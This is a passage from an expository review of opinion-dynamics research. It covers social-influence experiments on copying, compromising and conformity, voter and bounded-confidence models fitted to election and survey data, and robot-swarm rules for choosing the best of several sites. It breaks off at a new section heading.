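Chacoma and Zanette (2015), in *Opinion Formation by Social Influence*, asked 85 science and engineering students in Argentina 20 questions with numerical answers and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 5. In a second round, the students saw a reference answer next to their own and could revise. For half the questions, they believed the reference answer came from one earlier participant, whose confidence they also saw. For the rest, they believed it was a group's average. The researchers had actually drawn every reference answer at random from within 20% of the true value.

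| Response | To one person's answer | To a group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their own answer | 61% | 53% |
| Compromised | 25% | 38% |
| Adopted the reference answer | 14% | 9% |

An earlier experiment, reported in *Social influence and the collective dynamics of opinion formation* (Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues, 2013), found the same order of frequency. The 59 participants answered 15 general-knowledge questions, and each saw another participant's real answer. They kept their own answer 53% of the time, compromised 43% of the time and adopted the other answer only 4% of the time.

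Relative confidence mattered a great deal in both experiments. According to the curves Chacoma and Zanette fitted to their data, students who were as confident as the other person kept their answer about 68% of the time and adopted the other one 8% of the time. For students who had no confidence in their own answer and saw one given with full confidence, the figures were 10% and 62%. People seem to copy mainly when they think the other person knows the answer and they don't.

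Adopting and compromising have very different effects on a large group. Suppose everyone in a well-mixed population moves a fraction I of the way towards a randomly chosen person. The variance of their opinions then falls, on average, by a share

2I(1 − I)

Compromise narrows the spread of opinions. If everybody moves halfway toward another person's opinion, the variance falls by half. If everybody copies (I = 1), the variance falls only through the slow random drift of the voter model, because copying passes opinions around without bringing them closer together.

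However, a modest amount of compromise is enough to bring opinions close together. In the model that Chacoma and Zanette built from their results, nearly all agents become fully confident, and about a quarter of their meetings end in a compromise between the two opinions. This cuts the variance of opinions by about 8% each time everyone has had one meeting, so the standard deviation halves about every 16 meetings. At one meeting a day, a city of a million would come close to agreement within months, compared with 1,900 years in the voter model.

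That prediction assumes that everyone is equally likely to keep their opinion on any given occasion. If the same people kept theirs every time, they would be stubborn agents, and two of them with different opinions would prevent consensus. The percentages in the table are consistent with either case.

For *Modeling Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, Das, Gollapudi and Munagala (2014) ran two online surveys with about 200 people each. In the first, people estimated the number of dots in three images. In the second, they estimated the monthly sales of two cars and two soft drinks. They then saw up to 20 answers, supposedly from earlier participants, and answered again. Das and colleagues classed each response as stubborn, averaging or copying. About 63% of people in the first survey and 55% in the second fell into the same class on every question. People therefore differ in how they respond,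 but many also change their behaviour from one question to the next. To find out whether anybody is truly stubborn, researchers would need to expose the same people to opposing views on the same issue many times.

Copying was also far more common here than in the other two experiments. On two of the sales questions, people whose first answer was far from a tight cluster of 20 answers ended up in or near the cluster about 75% of the time. They hardly moved about 15% of the time, and few stopped in between.

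Some of this apparent copying may be averaging. If 20 people all say roughly 50,000 and you said 500,000, you might decide your answer was a mistake and take the mean of theirs, which would give you about the same answer as copying one of them. The dots question with 20 answers distinguishes averaging from copying better, because the answers shown formed three clusters. About 40% of the people whose guesses were well above all of these answers moved close to the nearest cluster, which neither a plain mean nor a random choice among the 20 would predict.

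Das and colleagues propose a biased voter model to explain these results. An agent considers its neighbours' opinions one at a time, starting with the closest to its own, and adopts each with probability p, stopping once it adopts one. If it adopts none, it either keeps its opinion or moves to a random point between that opinion and the closest one it has seen. With p = 0.1, an agent with one neighbour copies 10% of the time, while an agent with 20 neighbours copies 88% of the time. This matches the finding that people copied more and averaged less when they saw more answers.

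If influence connects everyone and nobody is completely stubborn, this model can settle only at consensus. But reaching consensus may take extremely long, because agents surrounded by allies nearly always copy an ally. With p = 1/2, a tight circle of 20 people who agree would go about a million steps before any of them adopted an outside opinion.

### Do first opinions keep their pull?

Someone who moves only part of the way towards others' opinions may be giving weight to their own current opinion or, as in Friedkin and Johnsen's model, to their first one. Only weight on the first opinion makes disagreement last. An experiment needs at least two rounds of revision to distinguish these explanations.

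Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *Modelling influence and opinion evolution in online collective behaviour*, ran such an experiment with 861 people in groups of six. The participants estimated either the number of items in a picture or the percentage of it that was a given colour, for 30 pictures in a row. They first answered alone, then saw all the others' answers and revised twice. More accurate answers earned more money. The researchers modelled each revision as a move by a fraction α towards the group's mean:

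new x_i = x_i + α_i (mean − x_i)

Suppose the group's mean stays about the same. If people give a constant weight to their current opinion, α should be equal in both revisions. If they are attached to their first answer, as in Friedkin and Johnsen's model, they should reach their final position in the first revision, and α should be zero in the second. Neither model fits on its own, because the median α fell from 0.34 to 0.18 in the counting task and from 0.32 to 0.20 in the colour task.

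How opinions change in later rounds depends on whether α keeps falling. In the colour task, the median distance from the group's mean fell from 5.5 points to 4.2 and then to 3.5, drops of 24% and 16%. If it kept falling by 16% per round, it would be below one point after eight more rounds. If each percentage drop were instead two thirds of the previous one, the distance would never fall below about 2.5 points, or 46% of its initial value. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues suggest that groups may therefore never reach consensus, even though nobody ignores distant opinions. They recommend an experiment with many more rounds.

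People may also have moved less the second time because they had little new to learn. Before the first revision they saw five answers for the first time, but before the second they mostly saw the same five people's adjusted answers. Anyone who understood this had good reason to stop revising, which is also the objection to Lehrer's argument for repeated averaging. To test this explanation, researchers would need to run more rounds, replace some group members partway through, and see whether people make larger moves again when they see new opinions.

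Mei and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using data from an experiment of the same design. Some of their models tied people to their latest answer and others to their first. They single out the models that used the latest answer for their remarkably low prediction errors. This is evidence against a lasting influence from the first answer, at least for guesses about dots. But the weights people gave their own answers changed over time, which is also a problem for any model that treats them as fixed.

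People also respond inconsistently to the same information. In a control experiment, Vande Kerckhove and colleagues showed participants ten of the pictures twice without telling them. The other five group members were artificial, and the researchers shifted their answers to keep them the same distance from the participant's own answer both times. People still revised differently on the two occasions. This variation accounts for roughly two thirds or more of the averaging model's prediction error, so a better model could improve on it only a little. It also gives real groups a constant source of the small random changes that can break up frozen disagreements and prevent perfect agreement.

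None of these participants had much reason to care about their first answer. Friedkin's students, who debated how much risk somebody should take, had more of a position to defend, and his model predicted their changes of opinion well. A long experiment on an issue people care about would be a better test than another experiment with dots.

### Does distance end influence?

Chacoma and Zanette found no sign of a confidence bound. In their experiment, the distance between a student's answer and the reference answer had hardly any relation to whether the student kept their own answer, compromised or adopted the reference. Moussaïd and colleagues, by contrast, found that influence was strongest at middle distances. People who saw a similar answer usually kept their own and often became more confident. People who saw a very different answer revised their own less readily, but most still compromised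 if the other person was much more confident.

The two teams measured distance differently, which may explain part of the contrast. Moussaïd and colleagues divided the gap between two answers by the participant's own answer. Someone who guesses 100 and hears 10 is 0.9 away, while someone who guesses 10 and hears 100 is 9 away. They counted answers as far apart when this distance exceeded 1.1, which a lower positive answer can never do. Their finding about distant answers is therefore about answers more than twice as high as the participant's own. Chacoma and Zanette used logarithms, which treat higher and lower answers alike. But their reference answers were always close to the truth, so students whose answers were far from them were usually very wrong, and some may have realised it.

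Experiments that ask questions of fact are also unlikely to find people with closed minds. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, used issues with no correct answer. In their first study, 89 sociology students in the Netherlands gave their opinions on several issues on a scale from 0 to 100, and saw one other person's opinion on each. The further away that opinion was, the more they moved towards it. The fitted equation predicts a move of about 2 points for a student 20 points away, and about 13 for one 60 points away.

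Some of this slope may come from imprecise answers. Someone who carelessly answers 95 will probably give a lower figure next time, whatever they see in between. Because most other people's opinions are also lower, this change could look like influence from people with distant opinions. A comparison group that answered twice without seeing anyone's opinion would show how much of the movement comes from imprecise answers.

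Takács and colleagues also tested whether people move away from the opinions of those they dislike. In a second study, 100 students interacted with real partners. In some rounds, the students learned beforehand whether the partner had betrayed them in a game, sent them an insulting message or studied a different subject. After seeing the partner's opinion, they moved away from it 8.7% of the time in these rounds and 7.4% of the time in ordinary ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. However, the information lowered the partner's average likeability rating only from 60 to 57 out of 100, so the study provides little evidence about real hostility.

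For a follow-up, Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, used Facebook advertisements to recruit people in the Netherlands who were interested in politics. In the first study, 199 participants read short arguments for or against development aid and tax deals for multinationals. The researchers fitted the equation

change in opinion = α × (1 − γd) × (argument's position − own position)

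where d is the distance between the two positions as a share of the whole scale. If γ is zero, distance doesn't weaken influence. If γ is above 1, people further away than 1/γ move in the opposite direction. The estimates put this point at about 80% of the scale, and imply a largest average move of about 4 points out of 100, at a distance of 40. But the equation with distance in it predicted the data no better than one without it, so the evidence that people move away is weak.

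The wording of an argument had a clearer effect. In the fitted model, participants moved towards an argument that appealed to values associated with their own political side, however far it was from their own opinion. Right-wing participants moved away from arguments that appealed to the other side's values. A week later, the effect of wording had largely gone, but the overall change of opinion among the 62 people who returned was at least as large as before, so they had not moved back towards their first opinions.

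The second study replaced the researchers' arguments with short statements by earlier participants. The opinions of the 272 people in it changed no more than those of people who had read no statement. Because Keijzer and colleagues detected no influence from the statements, they can't say whether distance weakens it.

They also simulated 50 agents using the estimates from the first study. When any two agents could meet, opinions converged, even though agents occasionally moved apart. This makes sense because, if opinions start evenly spread, only 4% of pairs are more than 80% of the scale apart. When agents met only those with the most similar opinions, separate clusters remained.

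One large experiment seems to support the idea that people need to have something in common to influence one another. Balietti, Getoor and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing opinion polarization*, matched online participants with the writers of 158 short essays on whether the government should redistribute wealth. Participants first saw a profile highlighting what they shared with the writer, such as a home town or a favourite team, and then read the essay. Those who felt close to the writer were 86% more likely to move towards the writer's view. Reading an opposing view greatly reduced closeness, whereas reading a similar one increased it only moderately.

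Starnini and colleagues interpret this as support for bounded confidence, but it supports a weaker claim. An 86% higher probability might mean 37% instead of 20%, and 20% is far from zero. Balietti and colleagues found that readers tended to move towards the author's view however much they had disagreed at first. The researchers made closeness more likely by varying what people had in common, but they did not assign closeness itself, and someone who finds an essay persuasive may also feel closer to its author.

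The results are easier to reconcile if personal closeness and agreement are separate. Strangers may influence each other even when their opinions differ widely, and more so if they have other things in common. If disagreement also makes people feel less close, it weakens influence indirectly, especially in later meetings. An experiment with a single exchange between strangers would miss most of this effect. A better experiment would have the same pairs meet repeatedly and randomly assign both how close they are and how much they disagree.

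None of these experiments found a distance between opinions beyond which influence stops. This matters for convergence because, if influence only weakens with distance, a connected group can still agree, though perhaps very slowly. But participants in all these experiments had to look at the other opinion. In terms of the copying rule, the researchers measured the similarity factor and set the influence weight themselves. Outside the laboratory, people can avoid those they disagree with, so dropped ties remain a plausible cause of lasting division. To test this, researchers would have to let participants choose whose opinions to see.

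Longer exposure to political opponents has had mixed effects. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* describes an American experiment in which liberals received incentives to visit sites such as Breitbart for 12 days, and conservatives to visit sites such as Mother Jones. Hardly any participants moved further from the other side as a result. However, Starnini and colleagues review a Twitter experiment in which conservatives became more extreme after seeing opposing content that a bot reshared.

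They also describe a British experiment in which people discussed immigration policy by video, and opinions became more extreme in like-minded groups. Neither copying nor averaging explains this, because neither can move anyone beyond the range of opinions already in the group. One explanation is that people exchange arguments as well as positions. Two people who lean the same way for different reasons may each learn a second reason and come to hold a stronger view. In an experiment by Mäs and Flache that Starnini and colleagues cite, such exchanges could produce polarisation without anyone moving away from another person's opinion.

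### Is one voice enough?

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a participant sat with several actors who all gave the same wrong answer to an easy question about the lengths of lines. Many participants went along with them at least some of the time. Asch reported in 1955 that one actor giving the wrong answer had almost no effect, while two led participants to err in 13.6% of answers and three in 31.8%. Larger majorities added little. Conformity fell sharply when one of the actors gave the right answer.

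Das and colleagues report that Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's experiment with anonymous answers and found nearly as much conformity. People therefore seem to treat a unanimous group's answer partly as evidence that it is correct, although some of Asch's participants may only have wanted to avoid standing out.

Psychologists disagree about how social influence grows with the number of people exerting it. Latané concluded that each extra person adds less influence than the one before, but others have found that a majority's influence is more than proportional to its size. Starnini and colleagues point out that experiments of the first kind usually involve people with no strong opinion, while those of the second kind usually involve people who already have one.

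A simple calculation shows why it could matter whether you already have an opinion. Suppose everyone's judgement, including your own, is equally reliable. If you have no opinion, the first person you hear is enough to persuade you, and later people who agree change your view little. If you already think A, one person who says B only leaves you undecided, and a second persuades you of B, so the second person has more effect than the first. Asch's figures follow this pattern, except that it took more opposition to sway his participants, who could see the right answer for themselves.

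In the dots survey by Das and colleagues, about 65% of people changed their estimate after seeing one other answer, and about 78% did after seeing 20. Most had no real idea how many dots there were, so one answer was often enough to sway them. However, the picture also changed with the number of answers shown, which may explain some of the difference.

Asch's figures also don't translate directly into the models. When Asch varied the number of people opposing the participant, they were always unanimous. The models usually depend on the share of neighbours who disagree, and one opponent out of one is the same share as three out of three. The trials in which one actor broke the unanimity provide better evidence, because they changed the share and barely changed the number. Conformity fell sharply in those trials, as the q-voter model predicts when split panels have little effect.

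Starnini and colleagues identify a recent design that comes very close to that model. In one of the experiments by Dvorak and colleagues (2024), people in groups of three chose between two options, saw what the other two had chosen and then chose again. Each person thus faced a panel of two. Anyone with such data can work out how a large, well-mixed group would behave from just three numbers. Let a be the probability that people switch when both others disagree with them, b when one does and c when neither does. If x is the share who hold A, the drift in x is

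(2x − 1) × [(a − 2b) x(1 − x) − c(1 − x(1 − x))]

Close to an even split, the larger side grows only if

a > 2b + 3c

If 60% of people switch against two opponents, 20% against one and 5% against none, the larger side grows, because 60 is more than twice 20 plus three times 5. If 7% switch against none, that sum rises to 61 and the group drifts back to an even split. Whether a large group forms a majority may therefore depend on a few percentage points, including in how often people switch without being influenced. An experiment that measures only how often people conform misses the other two rates. Experiments would also need to have the same people choose several times, because someone who has already resisted two opponents may be less likely to yield the next time.

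There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Starnini and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used Twitter bots to control how many sources showed people a hashtag. The results fit a rule in which people adopt a hashtag after enough different sources have used it better than a rule in which each exposure has an independent chance of leading them to adopt it. Using a hashtag commits people to very little, so the number of sources needed may be different for opinions.

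### Reasoning about where opinions come from

In all these experiments, people hear opinions directly. In a network, the opinions a person hears may already have been influenced by one another, or even by that person's own opinion. Someone who reasons by Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities on new evidence, would try to work out what each neighbour originally knew and count it once, whereas someone who averages uses the neighbours' latest opinions without correcting for this overlap.

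*Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2020) compared the two methods among 665 people in Indian villages and 350 university students in Mexico City. Participants were placed in networks of seven, and each received a private, unreliable clue about which of two possibilities was true. They then guessed repeatedly, and after each round saw their neighbours' latest guesses. In the mixture of the two methods that best explained the guesses, about 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students behaved like Bayesian reasoners, and the rest followed the simpler rule.

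Averaging can leave a group divided here, although it would normally lead to consensus on the same network. The participants could only guess one of two possibilities, so an averaging agent goes with the majority of the guesses it sees, including its own. Suppose three friends all see one another's guesses, and each also sees the guess of one outsider. If the friends all guess A and the outsiders guess B, each friend counts three guesses to one for A in every round and never changes. The friends are a cohesive set, like those that preserve disagreement under the median rule. A Bayesian friend would realize that the repeated guesses of A add little information, and that an outsider who still guesses B may have good evidence for it. In theory, groups made up entirely of Bayesians end up making the same guess, unless the evidence leaves some of them exactly undecided.

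Whether a group converges depends on both the mixture of methods its members use and the format of their answers. If the friends could say that they were 60% sure of A, their numbers would reflect the outsiders' doubts, and even people who average would gradually change their answers. An experiment could test this by giving half its groups a choice between two guesses and asking the other half for probabilities, with the same networks and clues. If only the groups limited to two guesses failed to converge, the cause would be how little a guess reveals about a person's confidence.

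## Models of groups that must choose: electorates, laboratory teams, insects and robots

A rule that describes individuals well can still give wrong predictions about the group they form, because small errors build up over many encounters. To test those predictions, researchers need groups whose collective choices they can observe. Elections provide the most data. An electorate doesn't have to agree, since officials count the votes on a fixed day even if voters still disagree, but a good model should still predict how votes vary from place to place.

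### A voter model fitted to US counties

Fernández-Gracia, Suchecki and colleagues (2013), in *Is the Voter Model a model for voters?*, found two regularities in US presidential elections from 1980 to 2012. A party's county vote shares follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, which hardly changes even when the national average does. Nearby counties also vote alike, and the resemblance falls by about the same amount each time the distance between them doubles.

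One model of elections uses census data on where people live and work in 3,117 counties. In each round, each person copies someone else once on average, and is equally likely to copy someone from their home county or from the county where they work. The model also adds random shocks to represent everything else that affects votes, such as local media.

Copying makes counties more alike because commuters carry opinions across county lines, while shocks make them differ. Without shocks, every county would end up with the same vote share. Fernández-Gracia and colleagues chose the shock size that kept the spread between counties at 11 points. Much weaker shocks made the counties too alike, and much stronger ones made neighbouring counties stop resembling each other.

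The fitted model also reproduced how the resemblance between counties falls with distance, which the researchers had not used to fit it. It matched the spread of vote shares between congressional districts and between states. When they removed the longer commutes from the model, distant counties resembled each other too little. This is good evidence that political influence follows roughly the same geography as commuting.

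It is much weaker evidence that voters copy. Each shock hits everybody with the same home county and workplace county, and typically moves their vote share by about two percentage points per round. In a county of average size, with about 90,000 people, the randomness of copying moves the share by only about a quarter of a point. The average effect of copying is the same as that of averaging, so a model in which people averaged their leanings towards a party would fit about equally well.

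Fernández-Gracia and colleagues also started the model from the 2000 results and predicted how far each county would be from the national average in 2004. In 80% of cases, the prediction was between 0.6 and 1.5 times the true figure, and for congressional districts it was between 0.9 and 1.1 times. But most counties change little in four years, so repeating the 2000 figures might have done as well, and the researchers don't report that comparison. The model isn't meant to predict who wins, because it doesn't explain what moves the national average.

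The model may also fail in counties where the vote is very one-sided. The shocks are equally large whatever a county's current vote share, so they could push a share near 0 or 100% out of range. *Social Influence with Recurrent Mobility with multiple options* (2018), which extends the model to more than two parties, describes it as an open question whether the voter model suits voters in such cases.

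The model matched real changes best at ten rounds per election, or 2.5 a year. At that pace, a freely mixing population of about 279 million, the same size as the model's, would take some 77 million years on average to go from an even split to unanimity by copying alone.

### Survey opinions that hardly move

Votes reduce people's views to a choice between parties. In *Decomposing attitude distributions to characterize attitude polarization in Europe*, Gestefeld, Lorenz and colleagues (2022) analysed 4,155 distributions of answers given on a scale from 0 to 10 in the European Social Survey. Each distribution shows how people in one country answered one question in one year between 2002 and 2018.

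One of their measures of division amounts to the average distance between the answers of two randomly chosen people. It is zero at consensus and five points if half the population sits at each end of the scale. For the typical country and year, it ranged from about two points on personal happiness to about three on whether everyone has a fair chance of getting a job. Answers spread evenly over the scale would give 3.6, so people agree more than they would if they answered at random, but they are far from consensus.

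Gestefeld and colleagues found no Europe-wide trend in division over immigration, European unification or left–right position. Starnini and colleagues add that opinion distributions differ less from year to year than between countries or topics. Hungary is one exception. The estimated share of people there with a moderately negative view of immigration's effect on the country's culture rose from 36% to 53% between 2014 and 2016, although the average distance between people's opinions stayed about the same. When a whole country moves in one direction within two years, outside influence is a more likely cause than copying among neighbours. In Hungary, the migrant crisis and a new anti-immigration policy both fell within that period.

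The distributions often have several peaks, commonly up to five, with one at each end, one in the middle and one on either side of the middle. Three of these peaks could arise without any social influence, because people often treat the ends and the middle of a scale as "yes", "no" and "undecided". The peaks therefore may not be the camps that form under a confidence bound. There are also usually people between the peaks, where the basic bounded-confidence models leave gaps.

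Individuals can change their minds while the overall distribution stays stable. The survey questions new people in each round, so it would miss changes that cancel out. Its results are evidence against models in which a large population soon agrees, such as majority rule with free mixing, but they fit slow copying, attachment to first opinions and occasional spontaneous changes about equally well.

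Gestefeld and Lorenz (2023), in *Calibrating an Opinion Dynamics Model to Empirical Opinion Distributions and Transitions*, object that researchers often check only whether a model can produce a pattern such as polarisation, without comparing it with survey data. For example, Buzás and Szilva (2025), in *The charm of independent voters*, simulated 1,000 agents who met in pairs, and gave 200 "open-minded" agents twice the confidence bound of the rest. When opinions started around two peaks, most agents formed two large parties. The open-minded agents either stayed scattered between the parties or sided with them, and had still not settled after 100 million steps, although Chen and colleagues' theorem implies that they eventually must. Buzás and Szilva liken these agents to independent voters in the United States, but they did not fit the model to any voting data.

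Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026) set a stricter test in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*. They took six series from the European Social Survey in which opinions had changed more than usual, including trust in other people in Hungary and satisfaction with democracy in Finland. They fitted each model to the early rounds of the survey, then used it to predict each later round from the one before. They compared these predictions with a benchmark that assumed no change.

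None of the four models tested consistently beat it. Two were standard bounded-confidence models and two had more psychological detail. The fitting procedure had mostly chosen settings that stopped the agents from influencing each other, such as a confidence bound close to zero. A flaw in the procedure was probably not the cause, because it worked for three of the four models on data those models generated, provided opinions changed enough.

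The test penalises models with a lot of randomness. When opinions change little, even the model that generated the data can do worse than a prediction of no change. The four models did not include one-neighbour copying, which predicts almost no change from one survey to the next in a large, well-mixed population. It could therefore match the no-change benchmark but hardly beat it.

### Teams paid to agree

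*Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks* (Kearns, Judd and colleagues, 2009) studied people who, unlike voters, lost out if others disagreed with them. In each of 81 games, 36 students sat at separate screens and chose between red and blue. They saw only the current choices of their neighbours in a network, and could change their own as often as they liked. The students were paid only if all 36 agreed on a colour within a minute. But some earned more if the group agreed on red, and others if it agreed on blue. Students with a weak preference earned $1.25 for their preferred colour and $0.75 for the other, and those with a strong preference earned $1.50 and $0.50.

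The group agreed in 55 games, or 68%, and took 44 seconds on average when it did. In 54 of the games, half the players preferred each colour:

| Games with equal sides | Group agreed |
|---|---|
| Links placed at random | 11 of 27 |
| A few players with very many links | 20 of 27 |
| More links between the two sides than within them | 14 of 18 |
| As many links within sides as between them, or more | 17 of 36 |

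Hubs and contact between people with opposing interests therefore both helped. In an earlier task, where neighbours had to choose different colours, hubs had seemed to make the task harder. In *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus*, Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik later found again that the same change to a network has opposite effects on the two tasks.

In the other 27 games, the 6, 9 or 14 players with the most links preferred one colour and everybody else preferred the other. The group agreed in 24 of these games, each time on the colour of the well-connected minority. Most players began with the majority's colour and then switched.

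Copying one neighbour at a time gives well-connected agents more power, but not enough to explain these results. The networks had about 101 links, so the six best-connected players could have at most 57% of the link ends, and therefore of the social power. Groups with a minority of six must have agreed in at least six of their nine games. If players had copied a random neighbour, the minority's chance of winning six games out of six would have been below 4%.

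A more likely explanation is that players followed the majority of their neighbours. People with few links tend to be linked to hubs, so a colour that only the hubs hold can look like the majority choice to most of the group. Players could also see how many links each neighbour had. In a survey afterwards, 27 of the 36 said they had followed well-connected neighbours, or had been more stubborn when they had many links themselves. The players were all taking a course on network science, which may have made them pay more attention to hubs than other people would.

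Strong preferences made agreement less likely only when both sides had them. The group agreed in 14 of 27 games when both preferences were strong, in 19 of 27 when both were weak, and in 22 of 27 when one side cared more than the other. The side that cared more won 18 of those 22.

Players who held out longer for their own colour earned more on average, but no one held out every time. Even the highest earner accepted the less profitable colour in 27 of the 55 successful games. Only five of the 26 failures were due to players who held out against all their neighbours for more than the last two seconds. Complete stubbornness, which in theory rules out agreement, was therefore rare when it cost players money.

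Kearns and colleagues partly reproduced the results with a simple rule. An agent chooses a colour with probability proportional to the payment for that colour times the share of neighbours who have it. An agent with a strong preference and evenly split neighbours chooses the preferred colour 75% of the time, but only 50% of the time if three quarters of the neighbours have the other colour. If all the neighbours have the same colour, the agent chooses it too, so unanimity is an absorbing state: a group that reaches it stays there. The times that simulated groups took to agree had a correlation of 0.60 with the students' times.

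All 81 games used the same 36 people in one session, so the results may partly reflect that group's habits. The students also had to reach unanimity, which few real decisions require.

### Choosing the best of several options

In these games, neither colour was better for the group as a whole, but when a honeybee swarm chooses a nest, some sites are better for every bee. Engineers who want robots to make such choices call this the best-of-n problem. The group has n options, each with a quality ρ between 0 and 1, and succeeds if all its members settle on the best one.

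Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo (2014), in *Self-Organized Collective Decision Making*, solved it with a small change to the voter model, inspired by bees. In their weighted voter model, each robot repeats three steps:

1. In the nest, it advertises the site it currently favours, for an average time of ρ × g. Here ρ is the site's quality as the robot measured it, and g is a time that the designer sets.
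2. It then adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen robot that is advertising nearby.
3. It travels to the site it now favours, measures the quality and returns to the nest.

The robots never compare two sites, and they copy without regard to quality. Quality matters only because it determines how long a robot advertises before it copies again. Suppose that trips take no time and that a share x of a large swarm favours site A. Supporters of B reconsider at a rate of 1/(ρ_B g) and then adopt A with probability x, while supporters of A reconsider at a rate of 1/(ρ_A g) and adopt B with probability 1 − x. The drift in x is therefore

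x(1 − x) × (1/ρ_B − 1/ρ_A)/g

If the sites are equally good, this is zero and the model is the ordinary voter model. If A is better, support for A tends to grow, however few robots favour it at first. In the ordinary voter model, an agent that updates half as often as the others has twice the power. In this model, robots update less often while they favour the better site, so the extra power goes to that opinion instead of to particular robots.

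Each change of opinion is ρ_A/ρ_B times as likely to be towards A as away from it. From an even split, A therefore wins with probability

1 / [1 + (ρ_B/ρ_A)^(N/2)]

If site B is 87.5% as good as site A, a swarm of ten robots chooses A 66% of the time and a swarm of a hundred chooses it 99.9% of the time. Valentini and colleagues' simulations also show that larger swarms are more accurate. The time to consensus grows only with the logarithm of the number of robots, but it is longer when the sites are similar in quality.

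The swarm also chooses well with poor sensors. In one test, the sites had qualities of 1 and about 0.97, and random measurement errors with a standard deviation of up to 0.2 made no noticeable difference to how often the swarm chose correctly. By the formula, a hundred robots that start evenly split choose the better site 83% of the time. A single robot that measured each site once at the highest error level and picked the higher figure would be right only 54% of the time.

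The weighted voter model can reverse a bad decision. *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities* (2022) reports that a group that starts out unanimous for the worse option soon moves to the better one. Some agents must first rediscover the better option for themselves, because copying alone can't bring back an option that nobody supports.

But a group that changes its opinion easily is also easy to disrupt. In the same work, two stubborn robots on each side were enough to destabilise a swarm of 96 that used the plain voter model, consistent with Mobilia and colleagues' results on zealots. The swarm was more stable under cross-inhibition, in which a robot that meets an opposing opinion becomes undecided and adopts a new opinion only later.

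### Faster but less accurate

Copying one neighbour can take longer than a robot's battery lasts. Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo (2015), in *Efficient Decision-Making in a Self-Organizing Robot Swarm*, kept the weighted advertising but had each robot adopt the majority opinion among itself and its neighbours. With two neighbours and no travel time, the drift becomes

x(1 − x) × [x/ρ_B − (1 − x)/ρ_A]/g

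This is positive only if x is above ρ_B/(ρ_A + ρ_B). If A is twice as good as B, A needs more than a third of the swarm at the start. If B is 90% as good as A, A needs about 47%, so chance can easily leave A below the threshold. The comparison of the two rules below assumes that site A has quality 1 and the swarm starts evenly split, with times in multiples of g.

| Quality of B | Rule | Chance that 100 robots choose A | Time for A to reach 99% in a large swarm |
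|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Copy one neighbour | Almost 100% | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | Majority of three | Almost 100% | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | Copy one neighbour | 99.5% | 41 |
| 0.9 | Majority of three | 70% | 8.5 |

Majority rule therefore gains little when the choice is easy. When the choice is hard, majority rule is much faster but often picks the worse site, because it amplifies whatever lead an option has at the start. Valentini and colleagues used equations that include travel time to compare the rules. Majority rule was 1.6 times as fast in the situation they built for their robots, and up to 1,000 times as fast in extreme cases.

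In one test, 100 Kilobots used majority rule to choose between two sites, one twice as good as the other. The robots, which are 3.3 centimetres wide and move at about a centimetre per second, started with random opinions. In ten runs where each robot could count up to 25 opinions, including its own, support for the better site passed 90% after about 60 minutes. With at most five opinions, it took about 70 minutes. According to the equations, counting more opinions also makes the swarm less accurate, and counting an even number makes it slower and less accurate than counting an odd number, because a robot that sees a tie keeps its opinion.

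These robots are a useful test because their programming is known, unlike the rules that people follow. The equations predicted the swarm's outcome correctly, but the swarm took about three times as long to reach it as predicted. The real robots got in each other's way, and robots with the same opinion tended to be near one another. Valentini and colleagues did not run the weighted voter model on the Kilobots, so the comparison between the rules relies on the equations.

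### Acting before everyone agrees

Support for the better site rose above 95% among the Kilobots but never reached unanimity, because a few robots always had flat batteries or faulty motors. If the swarm had needed complete agreement before acting, it would never have acted.

Honeybees avoid this problem because the swarm prepares to leave when a quorum of scouts is at one site, not when the dancers agree. In other ways their choice resembles the weighted voter model, because scouts dance longer for better sites and most visit only one or two of the available sites.

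In the weighted voter model, a group that stops early decides faster but makes more mistakes. Suppose again that B is 90% as good as A and that 100 robots start evenly split, but they now act as soon as either site has 80% support. They choose A 96% of the time, compared with 99.5% if they wait for unanimity. In a large swarm, support for A reaches 80% in about 12g and 99% in about 41g. Majority rule would reach 80% in about 5g, but would still choose the worse site in about three cases out of ten. If the group can spare the time, it does better here to copy single neighbours and stop early than to switch to majority rule.

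The bees' threshold is a number of scouts at a site, not a share of the swarm, so a scout can respond to it without knowing how many other scouts there are or what they favour. But two sites can reach the threshold at about the same time, and a swarm can't fly to a new home while its scouts are divided.

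## Whether the agreed answer is a good one

The robots that copied single neighbours usually settled on the better site, but only because they kept measuring the sites and advertised the better one for longer. In most of the models so far, agents only pass opinions to each other, and nothing in the rules favours a true opinion over a false one.

Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong one, and each agent starts out right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. If agents copy one neighbour at a time until they agree, they all end up with one agent's starting opinion, and which agent that is doesn't depend on who is right. The group therefore ends up right with probability 0.6, the same as a single agent, whatever its size or network.

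A majority vote uses everyone's starting opinion, so it improves as the group grows. Repeated majorities in random groups of three do nearly as well:

| Agents | Copying one neighbour | Repeated majorities of three | One vote at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| 11 | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| 101 | 60% | 93% | 98% |

The discussions do slightly worse than the vote because chance sometimes overturns a narrow majority. With a thousand agents, both methods are almost certain to give the right answer.

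Majorities have this advantage only if individuals are right more than half the time. If each of the 101 agents is right with probability 0.4, voting gives the right answer about 2% of the time and copying 40% of the time. Some questions mislead most people. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports laboratory experiments on a version of the Delphi method, in which people answer, see others' answers and revise their own. Groups easily went wrong on questions that suggest a single compelling but false answer. Participants who first said they were unsure learned more from the others than those who were confidently wrong.

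Independence matters just as much. Suppose that one time in five, a misleading news report leaves each agent only 40% likely to be right, and the rest of the time each is 65% likely to be right. Each agent is right 60% of the time overall. But when the report misleads, the majority of a large group is nearly always wrong, so a majority vote can't be right much more than 80% of the time, however many agents vote.

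### When averaging finds the truth

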